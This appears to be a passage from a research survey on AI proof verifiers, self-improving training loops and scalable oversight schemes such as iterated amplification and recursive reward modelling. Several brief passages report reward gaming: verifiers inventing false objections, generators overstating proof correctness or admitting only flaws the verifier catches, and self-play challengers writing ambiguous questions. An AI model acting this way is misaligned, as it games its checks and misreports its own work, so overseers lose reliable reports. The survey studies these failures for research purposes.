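Many theorems have no final answer to compare with a known answer. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes ends with the statement being proved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test.

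### Training the verifier and checking its objections

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released in November 2025, is the closest published example of a loop that trains a checker for such proofs and then uses it to label its own training data. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call the checker a verifier and describe its training as follows:

1. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised candidate proofs.
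2. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0.
3. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score, without seeing a reference solution.

If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward for the prediction is

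R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The generator writes that n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), that at least one of these three consecutive numbers is even, and that their product is also divisible by 3. It doesn't explain the last point, which is true because one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. An expert gives the proof a score of 0.5.

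A verifier that points out the omission and predicts a score of 0.5 earns the full reward of 1. If it misses the omission and predicts 1, it earns 0.5. But a verifier that predicts 0.5 because it wrongly identifies the factorisation as an error also earns 1. The reward depends only on the predicted score, so the verifier can learn to report errors that don't exist.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with *meta-verification*, which means checking whether a checker's stated objections are real. Experts graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their grades. The verifier then continued training with the reward

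R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. The false objection to the factorisation now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

With this reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier gave these grades itself, so part of the rise could be judge hacking. Later evidence suggests that rewarding good reasons also helps with verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that rejected 67% of invalid proofs when its reward depended only on the verdict and 72% when it also depended on the reasons. This is a small difference on a test of 94 proofs, and their meta-verifier had an expert's analysis to compare with, unlike DeepSeek-AI's.

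### Rewarding the generator for proofs and for self-assessment

The verifier's score for a proof becomes the generator's reward. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made accurate self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

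R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. In the second line, s is that same score, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. These are possible rewards for the proof about n³ − n, if the format is correct:

| What the generator submits | Verifier's score | Own score | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
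|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gap and claims the proof is complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Leaves the gap and admits it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Explains divisibility by 3 and calls the proof complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator gets the highest reward by finding and repairing any gap in its proof before submitting it. If it can't repair a gap, it gets a higher reward for admitting the gap than for hiding it.

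But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can be wrong. If the verifier overlooks the gap and gives the proof 1, a generator that claims a complete proof can earn the full 1.00, while one that reports the gap and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88. Training therefore encourages the generator to admit only the kinds of flaw the verifier tends to notice.

The trained generator could pick out its better proofs. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the proofs it rated best out of 32 attempts scored well above its average. The final verifier did the scoring, so this result mainly shows that the generator's ratings match the verifier's. When the generator did not fully solve a contest problem, it typically identified the flaws in its proof, which is stronger evidence that it could judge its own work.

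### How the loop labels new proofs

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts AI-written lists of possible problems, and later automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times independently.
2. If an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses it m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
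3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis has found a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The idea is that confirming a stated objection is easier than finding a flaw, and that more attempts are more likely to find one. The paper doesn't give values for n, m and k. To see how the rule behaves, suppose n is 16, k is 2, the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, and the proof has a single fatal flaw:

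| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Proof labelled as flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 85% |

Repeated checking usually catches flaws that the verifier finds fairly often, but it rarely catches those that the verifier almost never finds. Most proofs with these rarely found flaws enter the training data as examples of correct work.

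This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures. People had chosen the problems, written the scoring rules, and graded the first proofs and analyses. The automatic labels were then used to train a better verifier, which was used to train a better generator, and the generator's harder proofs became material for training the next verifier.

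### Contest results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 candidate proofs and analysed each one 64 times, which is already 4,096 analyses. It then revised the best proofs using the reported problems, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. DeepSeek-AI's own experts graded the final proofs:

| Contest | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
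| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 out of 120 |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score in that Putnam competition was 90. The experts' grades are better evidence than the paper's comparison on 91 other problems, where DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier graded its proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the other two models, DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with a verifier of this kind.

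Other companies had already reached the same level at IMO 2025. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, as graded by former medallists, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified.

By late 2026, school olympiads had become too easy to show differences between the leading systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed perfect scores at IMO 2026, where only seven of 666 human contestants got one. Xiaohongshu said the IMO organisers had graded its solutions.

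University and research problems remained harder in mid-2026. Kong and colleagues tested models on problems they had selected for difficulty, and an AI verifier marked the solutions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven out of ten right on the second set of First Proof problems, which test usefulness for research. The formal proofs of famous theorems came later that year, and a kernel checked them.

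### How often AI verifiers accept flawed proofs

Kong and colleagues also measured how well AI systems check proofs. They collected 888 proofs by language models, and experts marked each as valid or invalid and located its errors. These are the results for five of the eleven verifiers they tested:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for good reasons |
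|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 61% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 35% |

The rates would probably be lower for an ordinary sample of proofs, because the researchers selected proofs on which an AI verifier gave conflicting verdicts across repeated runs. But a generator trained against a verifier will produce such plausible, hard-to-judge proofs more often.

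The last column shows that some correct rejections were partly luck. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its reasons matched the expert's well enough in only 55% of cases. Most of the flaws it missed were errors in reasoning, such as unjustified leaps or false claims, although it made relatively few such errors in its own proofs.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 check 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, so 85% of its verdicts were right, but the seven proofs it accepted were all wrong. Giving it a correct solution for comparison did not fix this.

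Mahdavi and colleagues also found that a verifier can score well without understanding any mathematics. On one set of graded proofs, they used a rule that marked a proof right only if it contained a line of three hyphens and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". This rule was correct 65% of the time and beat GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used the hyphens to separate sections.

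Training on graded proofs may teach a verifier similar shortcuts. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to check proofs, the share of proofs it accepted that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on one test. On problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions were correct, the same measure rose only from 60% to 63%, which could be chance. The researchers suspect the model had mostly learned to recognise stylistic faults, such as missing justifications.

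Human grades are noisy too. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct olympiad solutions and had two experts mark the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 tested models agreed with the human marks.

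### More checks and panels of verifiers

DeepSeek-AI was most confident in accepting a proof when all 64 analyses passed it. Kong and colleagues tested a similar rule with eight analyses on 94 proofs. Requiring all eight to accept a proof reduced the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%.

This is a real improvement that loses few valid proofs, but it would have been far larger if the analyses had made independent errors. If each analysis had a separate 23% chance of missing any flaw, all eight would miss it less than once in 100,000 proofs. Instead, about one invalid proof in seven passed, so the analyses must have missed many of the same flaws. Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar limit when they used repeated judgements to choose the best of several proofs. The choice improved with up to 32 judgements per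 proof and then levelled off.

The studies seem to disagree about panels. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging the scores of different judges generally did no better than the best single judge, and a majority of five votes did not stop GPT-5 from accepting flawed proofs. Wang and colleagues found large gains on 200 solutions to competition problems in which people had marked every wrong step. They scored verifiers by combining the share of wrong steps flagged with the share of right steps passed, so that 100 is perfect:

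| Verifier | Best single member | Panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five small or medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120B | 69.3 | 82.3 |

A panel greatly improved the weaker verifiers but added almost nothing to GPT-5.4. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120B gained 13 points, so the members did not have to be different models.

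The way a panel combines its findings probably explains much of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues replaced discussion with a majority vote, scores fell by 9 to 26 points, because members seldom flagged exactly the same step. Accepting any member's flag kept most of the benefit. Sometimes only one member may notice a real error, and a majority vote or an average then overrides the objection. DeepSeek-AI's labelling rule avoids this, because a few confirmed objections outweigh any number of approvals.

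Checking proofs step by step gave mixed results. An AI agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid research-level proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones, while simpler verifiers missed the flaws. Mahdavi and colleagues also split proofs into steps and required every step to pass, but this rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell. Losing correct proofs is often acceptable in training, so strict checking may still be useful there, but the first study's 21 proofs are too few to tell how many invalid proofs it would accept.

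### Proofs harder than any that people have graded

DeepSeekMath-V2 reduced the work its experts had to do, but its training problems came from contests, and experts can grade contest proofs. Checking the quality of the automatic labels also required experts who could tell whether a label was right. The results therefore show that a training loop can continue without people grading each proof, but not that it can continue on proofs that no person could grade.

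The case for going further is strongest for proofs that the loop labels as flawed. Such a label rests on a specific objection, and a meta-verifier may be able to confirm that a step is false even in a proof it could not have written or checked as a whole. A proof gets a label of 1 when the loop finds no problem, which is good evidence only if the verifier still catches flaws in harder proofs at least sometimes. If the verifier always misses some new kind of flaw, the next verifier will learn to accept it too.

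*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI verifiers on errors that experts overlooked, using mathematics papers whose authors posted a flawed result and later corrected it. The test proved very challenging for the verifiers. It can't measure false alarms exactly, because a verifier may find a real error that the authors still haven't noticed.

So far, mathematicians have made the final decision on whether an open problem has been solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, and experts then evaluated the results. They counted 13 as addressed. The AI seemed to have found new solutions to five of these, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

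A proof kernel could provide ground truth for some proofs that nobody can grade. In January 2026, Harmonic's Aristotle translated several of GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of Erdős problems into Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A developer could translate a random sample of the hard proofs that a verifier accepts and see how many the kernel accepts. A failed translation would not prove that the original was wrong, and a successful one might have corrected a mistake in the original, as in the factorisation that GPT-6 Astra corrected. The developer would therefore have to compare each translation with the original before counting the verifier's errors.

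## Letting a model learn from its own judgements

DeepSeekMath-V2 eventually labelled its own training proofs, but only after experts had graded the first ones. In a fully closed loop, the same model generates and checks the answers, and nothing outside it determines which are right. If a model could keep improving this way, it would need no experts or answer keys, and human ability would not limit it.

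### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, came close to this with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model had written these gradings, and the team kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round of the loop then worked like this:

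1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers to each request form a pair. Training teaches the model to favour the better one, and the new model starts the next round.

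| Model | Learned from | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | School maths problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Second | First model's judgements | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| Third | Second model's judgements | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model improved at judging as well as answering, although the loop gave it no new examples of grading. Training on 1,630 grading examples from human data had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds added only 3 points.

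The win rates are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 picked the winners. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. In blind comparisons on 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later models, so length may not explain the whole gain. The loop did little for mathematics and logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues suggested that it mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They stopped after the third model and expected the improvement to level off.

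Later work had the model judge its own judgements as well. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing methods still did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge a solution step by step instead.

### Sharpening

A model that learns only from itself receives no new information about the world, so it is not obvious why it should improve at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the improvement as *sharpening*. A model may be able to recognise a good answer that it seldom writes, and training on its own judgements makes it write that answer more often. In their definition, a sharpened model answers a question x with approximately

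the answer y that has the largest r_self(y | x)

Here r_self is the *self-reward*, any score the original model can compute for an answer without outside help. It could be a mark out of five, as in the experiment with Llama 2, or the logarithm of the probability that the model would write y.

Reinforcement learning usually moves the model only part of the way. With a penalty β for departing from the original model, the ideal result is

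new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r_self / β)

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question, and β is 1. If the self-reward is the log-probability, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a loop that repeats this process, taking the reward from the current model each time. The last column uses marks of 3, 5 and 2 as the self-reward instead of the log-probability.

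| Answer | Before training | Log-probability, one round | Log-probability, two rounds | Marks, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 78% | 94% | 21% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% | 78% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, rewarding its more probable answers raises its accuracy from 60% to 94% when A is right, but lowers it from 30% to 6% when B is right, because the model makes the same mistake more consistently. Rewarding the answer the model marks highest would favour B, but only because the model already judged B to be the best answer. If it had given its highest mark to C, training would have favoured C.

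Even the simple log-probability can help, because a model that picks the most likely word at each step does not always produce the most likely complete answer. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. This often gave better results than choosing word by word. They then trained some of the models on answers selected this way, and those models improved too.

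Sharpening also requires *coverage*, meaning that the original model must give good answers a reasonable probability. If the right answer is a fourth one that the model almost never writes, ranking A, B and C won't find it. Huang and colleagues prove that a reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual answers can need less coverage. The method still maximises the model's own reward, so it can't correct a wrong judgement.

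### Self-play with a program as referee

Self-play removes the need for people to supply questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent programming exercises and solve them, while the programming language Python supplied the right answers. Each exercise has a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the others:

- **Finding the output.** The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The model then has to predict that output without running anything.
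- **Finding an input.** The model sees the program and its output and has to name an input. Any input that gives this output when Python runs the program counts as correct.
- **Finding the program.** The model sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs. It has to write a program that also works on the hidden half.

The loop discards exercises that crash or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the results differ, because an exercise with random output has no fixed answer.

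The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. If one attempt in four succeeds, the proposer earns 0.75. This scoring makes the exercises get harder as the solver improves. The researchers supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The scores of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on exercises that people had collected. Larger models gained more, with the average rising by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and by 13.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one.

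Self-play raised the general 7B model, which had no instruction training, from 27.5% to about 38% on the mathematics tests. Qwen's developers had also released a version of that model with ordinary instruction training, which scored 37.0% on the same tests. Ordinary training could therefore have produced much of the gain, although self-play produced it without human exercises.

### Self-play with a majority vote

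*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside checker. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns rewards for writing questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the training label.

These are the scores on the project's *R-Zero* page for two Qwen3 models. The overall score also includes tests of general reasoning.

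| Stage | 4B, maths | 4B, overall | 8B, maths | 8B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Trained on questions from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

The models improved without an answer key, but about four fifths of the gain in mathematics came in the first round. The smaller model's overall score had started to fall by the third round.

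Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. VentureBeat reports that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model such as GPT-4. *AERO* (2026) found a steeper decline in a similar loop, where majority-vote labels were 35% accurate by the fifth round. Its own labelling method was more accurate, but its accuracy also fell. The most common answer is more often wrong as the Challenger moves to harder questions, so these declines don't mean that the models were getting worse at answering questions.

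Suppose six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. Majority voting rewards the six and trains the Solver to repeat its mistake, whereas checking with Python would reward the four. The errors in majority-vote labels are systematic because they come from answers the Solver already tends to give, like the 60% answer in the sharpening example when B is right. The Challenger makes this worse by selecting questions on which the Solver's attempts disagree.

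### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Even with a reliable checker, it is unclear how much reinforcement learning teaches a model that it could not already do. The dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

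1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but stops it from ever solving the second:

| | Chance per attempt, first problem | Chance per attempt, second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is more than five times as likely to be right on a single attempt, yet it can solve fewer problems.

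Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained using answer keys or program tests scored higher at pass@1, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

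With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass all its tests.

The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, produced a model that outperformed the original at every number of attempts tested. This fits the sharpening account, because the stronger model supplied solutions that the original did not already have.

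*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, shows that this is possible in principle. But its search found better moves than the network did alone, whereas the language models learned only from their own samples. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest better exploration, longer training and repeated interaction with an environment. Drawing 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, though the original model still scored higher at large k.

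How much the distinction matters depends on the checker. If a proof kernel can pick out the one valid proof among 256 attempts, a high pass@256 is useful in itself, and training that lowers it may do harm. Without a reliable checker, nobody can reliably find the one right answer among 255 wrong ones, so training the model to usually give the right answer is a large practical gain, even if it could already produce that answer occasionally.

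### Learning to solve problems by checking them

If a model's judgement limits what it can learn from itself, training that judgement directly might help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models to say whether their own answers to mathematics problems were right. The models received no reward for solving the problems. For comparison, the team trained other copies in the usual way, with a reward for right answers. These are the averages on six mathematics tests:

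| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models that had only practised checking solved about as many problems and needed much less text. Chen and colleagues think these models had learned to notice when their reasoning was going wrong. To test this, the team gave models partial solutions with planted mistakes and asked them to continue. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes more often.

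Training to solve problems did not reliably improve checking. When the models judged another model's solutions, this training lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2% and raised the 7B model's from 64.5% to 68.8%. Training to check solutions raised their accuracy to 65.7% and 69.5%, respectively. A loop that trains a model only to generate solutions may therefore not make it a better checker. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the best average for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

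The training used outside labels, so it was not a closed loop. A program compared every answer with a reference answer, and the model earned its reward by predicting the result of that comparison. The study shows that a model can learn about as much from known answers by judging as by solving, but it doesn't show that a model can learn without known answers.

The total improvement may also be modest. With a majority vote over 32 answers, the smallest model solved 52.2% of one set of problems before any training, 54.2% after training to solve problems and 55.2% after training to check answers. Chen and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

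### Where closed loops stall

R-Zero and the self-rewarding experiment produced real gains, but neither shows a model learning something it had no way of recognising. The sharpening account predicts that such training will slow down once the model usually gives the answers it judges best. Other researchers have found further reasons why it stalls.

*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play often becomes unsustainable after early gains, and attributes this to questions that look different but need the same skills. The Challenger, which writes the questions, can also return to old types of question in later rounds if the program checks for variety only within the current batch. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that traces the plateau in long self-play runs to reward hacking by the Challenger. For example, an ambiguous question may divide the Solver's answers just as a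 hard one does, without teaching the Solver anything.

Continued training can also erase a model's gains. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 25% to 81% on programming problems within about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such collapses are.

The evidence is more encouraging when the model keeps getting new data. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model without labels to locate places in satellite and aerial images from written descriptions. Its accuracy on new images rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, by which point it had nearly levelled off. When the researchers doubled the accumulated data at each stage instead of reusing the same pool, both the model and its checker continued to improve. They conclude that the fixed pool had caused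 most of the plateau.

The accuracy of a model's own labels can also rise, as it did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026). This method starts with a small set of labelled examples, then selects which of the model's labels to train on, moving gradually to harder questions. R-Zero's Challenger starts without labelled examples.

Several successors to R-Zero also bring back outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a few human examples and trains the Solver on questions of medium difficulty. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that use a search engine, and reports that they match or exceed strong systems trained on human-supplied questions and answers. The agents write their own exercises, but the search results can contain facts the model did not know.

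## Using each generation of models to oversee the next

A model that trains on its own judgements can learn only the answers it can already recognise. Two proposals from 2018 aim to overcome this limit by having a person direct several copies of the current model. The person and the copies may together manage tasks that neither could manage alone. Their work trains the next model, which then replaces the current one as the person's helper.

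### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *iterated amplification*, a training method for questions too hard for a person to answer or grade. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer without splitting the question.

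One of their test tasks is easy to follow by hand. A list shows where a piece on each position moves next, and the question is where a piece ends up after many moves. Here is a small list with eight positions:

1→4, 2→7, 3→1, 4→6, 5→3, 6→8, 7→5, 8→2

The person can look up only single moves, so the first two rounds go like this:

1. The questions ask for two moves. A piece on 5 moves to 3 and then to 1, so the person can answer without help. After training on many such answers, the model can give the result of two moves directly.
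2. The questions ask for four moves. The person asks one copy of the model where a piece on 5 will be after two moves, and it answers 1. Another copy answers that a piece on 1 will be on 6 after two more. The model then trains to answer 6 directly.

A third round can combine two four-move answers to cover eight moves. After five rounds the model can handle 32 moves, although the person never combines more than two answers at a time. In the actual training, the rounds overlapped and the list changed constantly, so the model could not memorise it.

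The researchers tried five tasks of this kind, with a fixed program in place of the person. Models trained by amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained directly on the right answers, which needed tens of millions of examples. The program had to demonstrate the splitting only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to imitate it and did the rest of the splitting.

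AlphaZero also trained on the output of a stronger, slower version of itself, but the rules of the game determined who had won. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits the question and combines the results. Christiano and colleagues hope people could use amplification to compare two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model would estimate the costs, forecast demand and look for groups of passengers that each design would serve badly. The person would then weigh these findings against each other, and the model would learn those value judgements too.

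A program split the questions in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can split such questions well. But the splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because the answers of ten copies working together are worth learning from even if they are only slightly better than one copy's. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that adds a safeguard, in which the person and the helpers also inspect the model during training.

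### Recursive reward modelling

With amplification, the model learns to copy answers the team has written. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the team should only judge answers, so that the model can find better ones than the team could write. A *reward model* learns to predict the person's ratings, and the generator trains on its scores. In *recursive reward modelling*, generators trained this way help the person rate the next generator's answers.

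One of the paper's examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating thousands of whole novels would take far too long, so the work could proceed in two rounds:

1. The person trains helpers for narrow jobs, such as summarising a plot, describing how the characters develop and checking the grammar. The person can rate this work on short texts. A reward model learns the ratings, and the helpers train on its scores.
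2. A new model writes whole novels. The person rates each one after reading the helpers' reports and perhaps a few chapters. A second reward model learns these ratings, and the novelist trains on its scores.

This works only if judging is easier than doing, which Wentworth disputes. The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the story contradicts itself, the novelist has little reason to avoid contradictions. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list the aspects to check and another look for omissions. In each further round, the person has to trust the helpers with a larger share of the judging.

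### How errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model. Suppose each handover from one generation to the next has an independent 95% chance of keeping the oversight reliable. The chance that it is still reliable after ten handovers is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each handover to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

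In amplification, errors can also multiply within a single answer. The four-move answer was right because both two-move answers were right. If two-move answers are right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, four-move answers will be right 98% of the time and 32-move answers only 85%. In the experiment, the team at each level of difficulty was only slightly less accurate than the model had been one level below.

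The assumption of independent, permanent failures may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The table compares it with two alternatives:

| What happens at each handover | Reliable after 1 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable oversight fails 5% of the time, permanently | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| It fails 5% of the time, but each new generation repairs a fifth of inherited failures | 95% | 85% | 81% |
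| The failure rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each time | 95% | 70% | 37% |

In the second case, reliability never falls below 80%, no matter how many handovers follow, because repairs eventually balance new failures. A later, more capable model might make such repairs by catching what its predecessor missed. Leike and colleagues suggest using several models together and training some of them to look for mistakes. Evidence from outside the chain, such as an experiment, a formal proof or a new set of human labels, would help most.

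The third case could arise if each generation is harder to check than the last, or if training reinforces inherited errors. A new model trained on faulty verdicts has been rewarded for agreeing with them, so it is less likely to correct them. It may also produce more work that its judge wrongly accepts, as Wang's small generators did.

The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect in alignment research could spread this way. If AI agents help people work out how to align the next agent and nobody notices a flaw in the solution, people will train that agent and wrongly believe it is safe. Later generations are unlikely to fix the flaw because nobody will be looking for it.

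### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied a single handover in which the supervisor is much weaker than the model it trains. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. They compared three models on each task:

- The supervisor is a small model trained on the right answers.
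- The student is a large model trained on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.
- The ceiling is the same large model trained on the right answers.

Their measure, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is the same calculation that gave the 45% for debate training:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0.

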